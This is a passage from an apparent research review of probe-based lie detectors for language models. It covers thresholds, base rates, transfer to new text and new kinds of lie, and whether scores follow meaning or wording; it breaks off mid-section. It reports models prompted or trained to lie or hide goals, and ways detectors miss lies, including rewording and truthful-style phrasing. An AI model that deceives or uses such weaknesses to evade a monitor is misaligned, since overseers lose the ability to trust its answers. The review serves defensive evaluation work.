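The number of validation examples limited which thresholds Cundy and Gleave could choose. The strictest threshold they could identify flagged no honest answers in the sample and caught 50% to 60% of the lies. Any higher threshold would also have flagged no honest answers, so they could not use the sample to compare higher thresholds. They estimate that doing so would take thousands of examples.

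A 1% target for the false positive rate is more practical but still imprecise. With 300 honest answers, the threshold depends on the three that score highest, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. In AgentDecept, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% tripled the share of false claims caught, so an error of this size could make the reported miss rate almost meaningless. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold also drifts on new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an activation monitor with a nominal 10% threshold had an actual false positive rate of 11.4%.

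### What the error rates mean when lies are rare

Suppose a developer checks 100,000 answers, 1% of them are lies, and the detector performs as the corrected Apollo probe did, catching 73.2% of lies at a 1% false positive rate:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 732 | 268 | 1,000 |
| Honest answers | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Of the 1,722 flags, 732 (about 43%) are correct. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, the detector would catch 73 lies and flag 999 honest answers, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

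In the same table, 268 of the 98,278 answers that score low enough to pass are lies, so a pass reduces the chance of a lie from 1% to 0.27%. A pass would be much less reassuring if the model were already under suspicion. If half of its answers were lies, about 21% of those that passed would still be lies.

If lies become ten times rarer, a detector's false positive rate has to be about ten times lower to keep the same share of its flags correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks. With a 1% false positive rate, 47.6% of its interventions are correct when 1% of interactions are attacks, but only 8.3% are correct when 0.1% are attacks. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% brings the second figure up to 47.4%. A developer needs thousands of honest examples to set a rate this low.

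In these examples, all honest answers are equally likely to raise a false alarm, which is unrealistic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 in a setting where 2% of runs are attacks. 11.7% of its alerts were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were correct when they were all difficult cases. With a mixture of the two, there were about 12 false alerts for every true one. This detector is for hijacked agents rather than lies, but sincere answers that resemble lies, such as an honest "I don't know", could cause the same problem for lie detectors.

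### Moving a detector to different text

The thresholds so far were mostly applied to text similar to the text used to set them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text changes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They trained DolusChat detectors on models with up to 405 billion parameters and set each threshold to catch a chosen share of lies, so any mismatch between training and use shows up as extra false positives.

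When set to catch 90% of lies, detectors flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers on text similar to their training data, for every model above a billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on MASK, an honesty test that assigns models a role, and applied them to DolusChat. At the same 90% target, these detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. The false positive rate was lower for Llama models, but still higher than with a detector trained on DolusChat.

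Who wrote the answers also mattered. The replies in DolusChat come from other, more advanced models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on these replies and applied it to text written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model itself. At thresholds that caught most lies, the detector also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. A detector trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's own replies did badly on replies written by others. A deployed monitor would read the model's own text, so detectors tested only on replies from other models may look better than they are.

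If the developer instead fixes the false positive rate on one kind of text, the detector can miss lies in another. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *The Geometry of Lies*. They trained a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to the everyday requests in Alpaca. They then tested it on questions about hazardous topics, where Llama 3.3 70B sometimes falsely denied knowing the answer. The probe usually scored these lies higher than the honest answers (AUROC 0.936), but all 139 lies fell below the threshold set on Alpaca.

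Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set, so that each detector flagged 1% of the honest answers. Across six detectors and four models, the highest share of lies caught was 47%. So the choice of threshold explains some of the misses, but the detectors also score many lies below the highest-scoring honest answers.

### Performance on unfamiliar kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a detector built for one kind of lie can catch others. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers, all written by the four open models under study. Some lies follow direct instructions, and others come from a simulated insider trader or from a model trying to pass as something it isn't. In two of the datasets, the models lie because of further training. The benchmark sets its thresholds at a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca.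 Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instruction pairs have a balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets.

Al Zami and colleagues measured the loss more directly on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a separate probe on each of six datasets, five from the benchmark and one made of instruction pairs, and tested each probe on all six. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five. In 6 of the 30 tests on a different dataset, the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

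Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, looked for a better probe design. They compared seven kinds of probe on Mistral Small 24B, including ones that can use combinations of activations, and read each at 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The training data included 1,000 DolusChat examples. More complex probes gave only occasional improvements over logistic regression. For comparison, they also trained an "upper-bound" probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The AUROCs at the earlier and later layer were:

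| What the model lies about | Logistic regression | Upper-bound probe |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, as part of a game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The upper-bound results suggest that the activations often contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers, but that probes trained on other data don't use it. This information may not be about lying, since a probe trained on part of a test set can use any difference between the set's two groups. For example, nearly all of Llama's lies in the last dataset deny knowledge, and Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The upper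 bounds were lower on a second model, Gemma 2 27B, ranging from 0.61 to 0.92.

Moustafa and colleagues also report the share of lies that each probe caught at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Logistic regression caught 8% to 10% of the lies about the user's gender and at most 1% of the denials of hazardous knowledge. On answers to hazardous questions, it caught 96% of the lies at the earlier layer and 76% at the later one. But the AUROC at the later layer was 0.31, which means honest answers mostly scored higher than lies, so the probe was probably flagging a large share of both. Without the matching false positive rate, which the researchers leave to future work, the 76% is little evidence that the probe can detect these lies.

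The 13 model organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained, which cover seven hidden behaviours, are a harder test. The testers asked each one about its own behaviour and, as controls, about similar behaviours that it doesn't have. For instance, the testers also asked the gender models whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. A truthful "no" and a false one can therefore look very similar.

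For comparison, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The median results on the prompted lies and on the trained models were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
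| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy makes the failures look milder than they are. If the false positive rate had stayed at its 1% target, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that Apollo caught only about 5% of the lies, and 0.65 would mean that Did-You-Lie caught about 31%. The AUROCs fell less than balanced accuracy did. Apollo still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, so its scores contained some information that was lost by applying the threshold.

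The experiment by Hopkins and colleagues makes it less likely that the simplicity of linear probes, or training data written by other models, is enough to explain these failures. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, mainly using lies that open models had told under pressure. A fine-tuned model can pick up far more complicated patterns than a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations.

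Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of their lie types and tested it on the other half. On the familiar types, AUROC rose from 0.60 before training to 0.95. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning, and training for longer didn't close the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

Some results are more encouraging. A probe trained on instruction pairs reached an AUROC of 0.971 when Al Zami and colleagues tested it on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that Llama had written under system prompts new to the study. Cooney and colleagues found that all their detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 open models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that AUROC on DolusChat tended to rise with model size. But these results concern prompted lies or lies like those in the detectors'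 training data. Nobody has yet shown that detectors also work better on more capable models when the models have learned to lie through training.

### Why detectors fail on new kinds of lie

Many researchers suspect that detectors learn narrow features, meaning patterns that go with lying in the training data but not elsewhere. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability, involving ASCII text, also worked on feigned weakness at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also points to narrow features. It compared 2,000 probes and found that matching the training prompts to the type of deception raised AUROC by 0.108 on average. On one set of lies about known facts, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still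 poor.

If narrow features were the only problem, more varied training data should help, but the evidence conflicts. Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from combining datasets. Moustafa and colleagues trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together, and the mixture never performed best. When Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo on more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. However, Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC of 0.850 when trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, compared with 0.732 when trained on one. Variety seems to help in some cases, but it isn't clear which.

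Moustafa and colleagues suggest that some AUROCs fall far below 0.5 because models represent plain fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways, so a probe trained on fabrications tends to score false denials lower than honest answers. But on Llama, Al Zami and colleagues found that the same training recipe gave an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, so at least on that model, the reversal depends on which layer the probe reads. Someone who knew about the reversal could flip the scores, but they would need labelled false denials to discover it.

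Doubtful labels could make detectors look worse than they are. In the hazardous multiple-choice questions, where many labels rest on a disputed answer key, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 if every disputed label were wrong. But random labelling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain one of 0.13. Hopkins and colleagues also raise the possibility that some models have no information about why they gave an answer. In one of their settings, a model follows a star placed next to the wrong option and then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, a detector that relies on that information can't work.

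Fine-tuning may also change the activations that a detector relies on. To test this, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to do so. Apollo still performed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and the log-probability classifier scored 0.51. These two detectors therefore fail on this behaviour even without fine-tuning, which fits the narrow-features explanation. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted model but much worse on the trained one, so fine-tuning is the likelier cause of its failure.

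Cooney and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model, but this didn't prevent the drop. Their comparison covers one behaviour on one base model, and all 13 organisms come from two closely related Qwen models. The organisms also learned from lightly edited transcripts of a model that had been told how to behave, so they may still resemble prompted liars. A model that started lying for some other reason during training could be easier or harder to catch.

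## Does the score follow the meaning of an answer or its wording?

If detectors fail because they have learned narrow features, wording may be one of them. False answers in a training set are often worded differently from true ones, because somebody wrote them to conceal something. A probe that learns this difference will do well on similar data but may give a low score to a false answer that sounds like an honest one.

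Testers can separate the effects of meaning and wording on the score in two ways. They can change a few words so that a false answer becomes true, and check whether the score falls. They can also rewrite the whole answer while keeping it false, and check whether the score stays high. Cundy and Gleave tried both on a single question.

### Thirteen replies to one question

In Cundy and Gleave's example, an AI system runs a virtual museum with an exhibit about a company's environmental record. An internal log records that the AI invented the company's main achievement to make the exhibit more compelling. A hotel manager asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. Cundy and Gleave scored thirteen replies to this question, eight of which allow a direct comparison of meaning and wording. The last column below gives the probe's raw output for each score p, calculated as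 s = log(p/(1 − p)).

| Reply | True or false | Score | Raw output s |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reply from the dataset | False | 0.99999 | 11.7 |
| The same reply with a small edit | True | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −31.0 |
| Truthful reply from the dataset | True | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | −17.8 |
| False reply, shortened | False | 0.999999 | 13.9 |
| False reply with a few words typical of truthful ones | False | 0.9999 | 9.2 |
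| False reply in casual speech | False | 0.999998 | 13.1 |
| False reply in Russian | False | 0.9998 | 8.5 |
| False reply in verse | False | 0.9999993 | 14.2 |

Cundy and Gleave conclude that the detector captures whether a reply is true, not just its surface patterns. Most of the table supports this conclusion. The Russian reply and the reply in verse both scored above 0.999, although the Russian reply shares almost no words with the English one and DolusChat presumably contains little verse.

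The small edit is weaker evidence than it looks because it turned a "yes" into a "no" and made two verbs negative. A crude rule that treats negative words as honest would also have lowered the score. The phone-app example from the same dataset counts against that rule, since its truthful reply begins with "yes" and its false one with "no". Cundy and Gleave also added a "no", among other words, to the false reply, and this left its score at 0.9999. But a single question can't rule out subtler versions of the rule.

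Scores this close to 0 or 1 also hide differences in the raw output. The reply with the added words still scores 0.9999, but its raw output is 9.2, compared with 13.9 for the shortened reply. The two true replies are 13 units apart, though some of that gap may reflect content, since the dataset's truthful reply isn't entirely accurate about the company's plans. The edit that made the false reply true moved the raw output by 43 units. Truth therefore had the largest effect on this question, but something else also had a substantial effect.

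Cundy and Gleave wrote one false reply by hand to imitate truthful phrasing, and it scored only 0.07. The detector's raw output for this reply was −2.6, about halfway between its outputs for the dataset's false and truthful replies.

Whether a score of 0.07 counts as a miss depends on the threshold. At 0.999, the detector misses this lie, but it also misses about 20% of the ordinary lies in DolusChat. A threshold of 0.05 would catch it, but we can't tell from this example how many honest answers that threshold would also flag, because the example includes only two clearly truthful replies, both with scores below one in a million. The detector's successes also depend on the threshold, since at 0.9999 it would have missed the Russian reply.

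This result shows that wording can lower a score a lot, but not how often this happens in ordinary lies. It comes from one detector and one question, and the researchers designed the reply to expose a weakness. They call their analysis manual and subjective, and they invite more systematic study. Of the remaining replies, one was noncommittal and hard to label. The other three came from models trained with the detector's help, which raises a separate problem, since training may have selected replies by their scores.

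### How style gets into the score

A linear probe adds up contributions from different properties of an answer. Suppose that only two properties matter. The first, f, is 1 if the answer is false and −1 if it is true. The second, g, is 1 if the answer has the style of a typical false training answer and −1 if it has the style of a typical true one. Leaving out the constant, the raw output is

s = (weight on f) × f + (weight on g) × g

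Suppose that style and falsehood always coincide in the training data, so every lie has f = 1 and g = 1, and every honest answer has f = −1 and g = −1. If the builder sets each weight to the average for lies minus the average for honest answers, each weight is 1 − (−1) = 2. A typical lie then gets s = 2 + 2 = 4 and a score of 0.98.

A false answer in the style of a true one has f = 1 and g = −1. Its raw output is 2 − 2 = 0 and its score is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss it. The model's activations still represent the answer as false (f = 1), but the score drops because the probe also weights g. A probe's score can therefore depend on style even when the probe uses a real representation of truth.

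Logistic regression has the same problem. Builders usually add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. When f and g always coincide, nothing in the training data favours f. Only the sum of the two weights affects how well the probe separates the training answers, and splitting that sum equally gives the smallest penalty.

Style can even outweigh falsehood if it affects the activations more strongly. Suppose g is 2 or −2 instead of 1 or −1. Its weight, the difference of averages, doubles to 4, and its contribution becomes 4 × 2 = 8, while falsehood still contributes 2. A false answer in truthful style now gets s = 2 − 8 = −6 and a score of 0.002.

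An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this, because style and falsehood also coincide in test answers from the same source. The problem shows up only on answers that have one without the other.

### Matching the style of training answers

Builders can reduce the weight on style by training on some false answers in a truthful style and some true answers in the style of lies. In the first example, g is 1 or −1. If 75% of the false training answers have the style typical of lies and 75% of the true ones have the opposite style, the average g is 0.5 for false answers and −0.5 for true ones. The weight on style then falls from 2 to 1, while the weight on falsehood stays at 2.

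| Training answers whose style matches their label | Weight on falsehood | Weight on style | Score of a false answer in truthful style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |

When 50% of the training answers are in the "wrong" style, style doesn't predict the label, and the difference of averages gives it no weight. Logistic regression may stop relying on style at a lower percentage. If falsehood separates the training answers perfectly, even a few answers in the "wrong" style mean that relying on style increases the training loss. The effect is weaker when the activations are noisy.

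Style varies in many ways, and builders can match only the differences they think of. The most thorough solution is to use exactly the same words in both groups. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this with 306 true facts, using the same training design as the Apollo probe. They presented each fact once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and read activations only over the facts. Subtracting one group's average from the other then cancels whatever the wording alone contributes.

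Bajwa and Poesio built five probes this way on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two sets of scenarios. The first set had 27 scenarios, each in two versions with the same question and answer. Only the background information in the prompt differed, which made the answer honest in one version and deceptive in the other. A classifier given only the answers would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but four of the five probes exceeded 0.95. Those four must use something other than the words of the answer. They could still be using the wording of the prompt, which also affects the answer's activations.

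The second set had 371 role-playing scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive answer in different words. The best probe reached only 0.706, so removing wording differences from the training data wasn't enough for a probe to work when wording varied. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is a plausible reason, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on the same scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model. Another possible reason is that identically worded pairs remove the average difference in style but contain no examples of how rephrasing an answer changes the activations. If these changes overlap with the direction the probe has learned, they add noise to the score.

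Moustafa and colleagues tried restricting the probe instead of the data. One of their designs classifies each activation using only its positions along two directions, one for truth and one for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negative). This restriction should make surface phrasing harder to fit, but the probe did only slightly better than ordinary logistic regression. This may be because style also affects an activation's position along the truth direction.

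A third approach is to cancel the effect of style when scoring. *Telling FIBS* adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, scores the transcript once with the reply "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtracts one score from the other. Both transcripts contain the same original answer, so anything it adds equally to both scores cancels out. This method achieved an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models trained to hide a goal. However, using the model's own preference for "Yes" or "No" as the score worked about as well across all eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking the question rather than from reading the activations.

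### Larger tests of rewording

The studies that systematically changed wording reached very different results. At one extreme, Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that rewording almost completely stopped a probe from working. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes then distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

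Zolfaghari next rewrote 106 questions in three ways, by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating them into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends substantially on the phrasing of the training questions.

But other results in the same study make this explanation doubtful. On a separate set of exam questions, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models. If they depended on the exact phrasing of the training questions, they should have failed on new ones. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.587 after replacing words, 0.593 after restructuring and 0.579 after translating into another language and back.

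Part of the explanation may be that the probe had learned to recognise a particular model rather than a kind of answer. When Zolfaghari trained two versions of a model on data unrelated to honesty, a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated these control versions overlapped little with the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two are distinct. But each pair of fine-tuned models may differ in its own way, so the honest and dishonest versions may still have differed in ways unrelated to honesty. When the model wasn't fine-tuned, probes on the same material reached only 0.72 to 0.84. Zolfaghari also warns that the models in the rewording test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. A probe that had learned to recognise the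 original pair could fail on a new pair whatever the wording.

The experiment also changed only the questions. And Zolfaghari doesn't assume the models knew the right answers, so their wrong answers may not be lies. The fall to 0.52 is a good reason to test a probe on reworded text, but weak evidence that changing the wording of a lie hides it.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, reached the opposite conclusion, that their probe detects correctness and not style. They made five versions of each correct and incorrect answer to 817 questions about common misconceptions, giving 8,170 answers in total. They then examined the activations of Qwen2-7B within the few directions that best separated correct from incorrect answers. The variation between answers was 17.4 times the variation between versions of the same answer.

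Cho and colleagues also trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on the new versions of answers to other questions. Its AUROC was 0.926, which they report as a 7.2% loss from 0.998 on the training answers. Most of that loss probably comes from the change of questions. With the original wording, their probes for this model reach about 0.91 to 0.94 on unseen questions, so the new versions barely lower the AUROC.

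This isn't surprising, because the five versions of each answer barely differ. One is the original, and the other four add a fixed opening phrase, such as "To be precise". The probe reads the last token, which comes well after the opening phrase and is the same in every version. Cho and colleagues also chose the directions using the correctness labels, which biases the 17-to-1 ratio towards correctness. Their result shows that this probe's score changes little when the opening changes, but they didn't test it on answers that express the same claim in different words.

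The same probes, which Cho and colleagues trained only on the questions about misconceptions, did badly on three other collections of questions, with an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model. Training on several collections and testing on one left out raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models tuned to follow instructions, but hardly raised it for three older GPT-2 models. This fits the two-property example, since different collections are less likely to share an accidental link between style and falsehood.

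Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the problem lies in the probe or in the model's activations. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, inserting negation, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. For each alteration, they trained a new probe on some of the altered statements and tested it on others. If the new probe works, the activations still separate true from false, so any failure of the old probe comes from the direction it learned.

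The new probes did worse as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text more unusual for the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell steadily from at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The decline appeared across four datasets and in most of the ten models, and it was steepest in the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. Translation also lowered AUROC, even though the translated text was no more unusual for the model. Translation errors could account for some of this loss.

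Negation, by contrast, barely harmed the more flexible of their two kinds of activation probe. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, and Haller and colleagues infer from their own result that the probes caused those failures, not the activations. More varied training data could therefore help with negation, but it might not help much with garbled text. Haller and colleagues point out that not all their alterations are realistic, and that natural paraphrases are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

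Replies that a model writes itself provide a more natural test. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected pairs of truthful and deceptive replies by Llama models to the same DolusChat prompts, and measured how often their detector scored the deceptive reply higher. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rate was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the model was told to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it deceived without being told to.

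The two replies in a spontaneous pair can have very similar wording, which would explain the lower figure if the detector relies on phrasing. In one pair, about the safety of donated shipments, both replies use nearly the same sentences and both score 0.09. But both tell the user about the security failure that the model had a motive to hide, so it is doubtful that the second reply is a lie. Two other published pairs have the same problem to some extent. Some of the detector's apparent failures on spontaneous lies may be labelling errors, so the gap doesn't show how much the detector depends on wording.

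### Why the results differ

Although these studies all concern wording, they changed different things:

| Study | What changed | What the probe separates | New probe after the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | One answer, rewritten by hand | Truthful and deceptive replies | No | Mostly unaffected, with one low score |
| Zolfaghari | The questions | Two trained versions of a model | No | AUROC fell to 0.52–0.59 |
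| Cho and colleagues | The opening phrase of answers | Correct and incorrect answers | No | AUROC of 0.926 |
| Haller and colleagues | Whole statements | True and false statements | Yes | AUROC fell as the text became more unusual |
| Bajwa and Poesio | The test scenarios | Instructions to be honest or deceptive | No | Mostly above 0.95 with identical answers, at most 0.706 with different ones |

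Differences in the amount of rewording explain part of the disagreement. An added opening phrase leaves the claim intact and may hardly affect a probe that reads only the last token, whereas a translation changes nearly every token. It also matters where the probe reads, because a probe that averages over the whole text, like Zolfaghari's, includes the activations of every changed word.

It may also matter where the model gets the relevant fact. In DolusChat, the fact is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare the reply with a sentence it has just read. Haller and colleagues' statements depend on facts the model learned in training, and unusual wording may make those facts harder to retrieve. This could explain why the Russian reply still scored 0.9998 while translation worsened the performance of Haller and colleagues' probes, though with only one Russian reply, the result could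 also be luck.

Together, the studies suggest that probes can pick up meaning across large changes in wording, but that wording also affects their scores, more with some training data than with others. None of the studies measures how often a detector misses a real lie after someone rephrases it without having seen the score, which is what an assessor most needs to know.

### Comparing a probe with a words-only classifier

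An assessor can find out how much of a detector's performance is possible from wording alone by training a second classifier that never sees the activations. The usual choice is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, followed by logistic regression. In its basic form, TF-IDF represents an answer by giving each word the value

number of times the word occurs in the answer × log(N/n)

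where N is the number of training answers and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 training answers, a word found in only ten of them gets 4.6 for each occurrence, while one found in 900 gets 0.1. The classifier knows which words an answer contains but almost nothing about how they fit together.

On some tasks, the words alone are nearly enough. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a words-only classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, because both involve distinctive vocabulary. It reaches only 0.83 at judging whether a text is positive or negative, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses activations, because that task depends more on how words combine. For example, "not bad" is praise even though "bad" is usually negative.

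Sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy, is closer to lying. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes with a classifier that sees only the words of the same responses. The words-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B, which was 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes, and 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below. Without this comparison, the probes' results would have looked like strong evidence about the models' internal states.

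The words-only classifier often does worse on text from a new source. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains a probe and a words-only classifier on synthetic conversations to recognise situations with serious consequences. The words-only classifier performed significantly worse than the probe on separate evaluation datasets. Testing only on the synthetic conversations might not have revealed the probe's advantage.

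*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it exceeds that of the strongest baseline without access to the activations. Its baselines include always guessing the more common label and a classifier trained only on the words. If the probe is 88% accurate and the best baseline is 83% accurate, the activations add five percentage points.

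The baseline should include simple rules as well as TF-IDF. In the tests on hazardous questions, a rule that checked whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. Length is another candidate, although length-only probes performed close to chance in Zolfaghari's study (0.49 to 0.52) and Cho and colleagues' (0.54).

A probe can use meaning without beating the baseline, because two classifiers can get the same AUROC for different reasons. It can also beat the baseline by using word order or something about the situation, such as whether the model is following an instruction. To tell whether a probe follows meaning or wording, an assessor needs answers for which the two predict opposite scores.

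### A test set for meaning and wording

The assessor can start with about 200 questions whose answers are easy to verify, and write several versions of each answer:

| Version | Truth | Wording | What s should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original false answer | False | Original | Starting point |
| Minimal edit | Becomes true | Nearly the same | Fall sharply |
| Paraphrase | Still false | Different | Change little |
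| Translation | Still false | Another language | Change little |
| Paraphrase of the edited answer | Still true | Different | Stay low |

The truthful answer should be "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. Otherwise a probe that responds to negative words could pass, as it could have on the museum question. Some edits should change a name, date or number, so that they don't involve negation.

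Whoever writes the paraphrases and translations shouldn't see the detector's scores, and other people should check that each version is still true or false as intended. All versions of an answer must also be in the same set, either training or test. Zolfaghari found that nearly identical activations in both sets had made one control experiment unreliable, because a probe could recognise a test example from its near-copy in the training data.

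The assessor should compare raw outputs as well as scores, since a score can stay at 0.9999 while the raw output moves several units. If a minimal edit changes s by 8 on average and a paraphrase changes it by 2, truth has about four times the effect of wording. An average can hide a few large drops, so the assessor should also count how many flagged lies fall below the threshold after paraphrasing. If the detector flags 150 false answers but only 135 of them after paraphrasing, rewording has hidden 10% of the lies the detector would have caught. The assessor should count translations separately, because a detector may work well in one language and poorly in another.

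Finally, the assessor trains a words-only classifier on the detector's training answers and runs it on the same test set. The assessor can copy the recipe in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, which fits a logistic regression to single words and pairs of adjacent words, leaving out those that occur in only one text or in more than 95% of texts. If the edits are properly balanced, this classifier should score close to 0.5 when distinguishing the minimal edits from the original false answers.

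Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on an ordinary test set and the words-only classifier has 0.95. If the probe's AUROC falls to 0.60 on the minimal edits, most of its original performance probably came from wording. If it is still 0.93, the probe can distinguish true from false answers even when their wording is almost the same, and the words-only classifier's high AUROC shows only that the original test was too easy.

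## Does the score follow lying or the situation around it?

The circumstances of a reply can mislead a detector, as can its wording. Researchers usually get a model to lie by telling it to or by giving it a character to play, so in much of the training data the lies come with unusual instructions and the honest answers don't. A probe can do well on such data by recognising the instruction, the character, or how predictable the reply is. Paraphrase tests don't reveal this, because rewording a reply leaves its circumstances unchanged.

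For instructed-honesty probes, the choice of instructions matters more than any other design choice. The 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* differ in the facts, the layer, the tokens and the pair of prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest. The pair of prompts explains 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma 2 9B, the layer explains 2.7% and the facts 2.5%.

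### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested how well probes work when a model plays someone with false beliefs about the world. They wrote prompts for 15 personas. Five are present-day, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five are fictional, including a British wizard and a Party member from *1984*. Five are historical, including a medieval physician and a Ptolemaic astronomer, who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. Each prompt describes the persona but doesn't tell the model how to answer.

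Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question in one short sentence, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. An automated judge kept a question only if all three models gave a correct answer as the assistant and a clearly wrong one as the persona. One of the researchers then reviewed the remaining questions. The final set had 1,486 questions and, with two answers per model, 8,916 responses. A persona's answer counts as a lie because it contradicts the assistant's default belief.

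The researchers then rebuilt eight earlier kinds of probe, most of which had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama's answers. But every lie in this data follows a persona prompt, and every honest answer follows the assistant prompt. A rule that flagged every answer after a persona prompt would have an AUROC of 1 without using the answer's content.

To remove this shortcut, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the same persona prompt. Both transcripts now start with the flat-earther's prompt and question, but one continues with the false answer and the other with the assistant's correct answer. Any difference between the two scores must come from the answer or how it fits the prompt.

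### Likelihood, belief and compliance

Giving honest and deceptive answers the same prompt stops a probe from using prompt differences to separate them, but it reverses other cues. Language models usually assign higher probability to their honest answers than to their lies. In the original data, the honest Llama answer, under its own prompt, was more probable than the matching lie in 83% of pairs. Under a persona prompt, the correct answer is the less probable one, contradicts the persona's beliefs, and disobeys the instruction to play the part. A probe that relies on any of these properties may therefore score the correct answer as a lie.

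Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each property by setting it against the truth:

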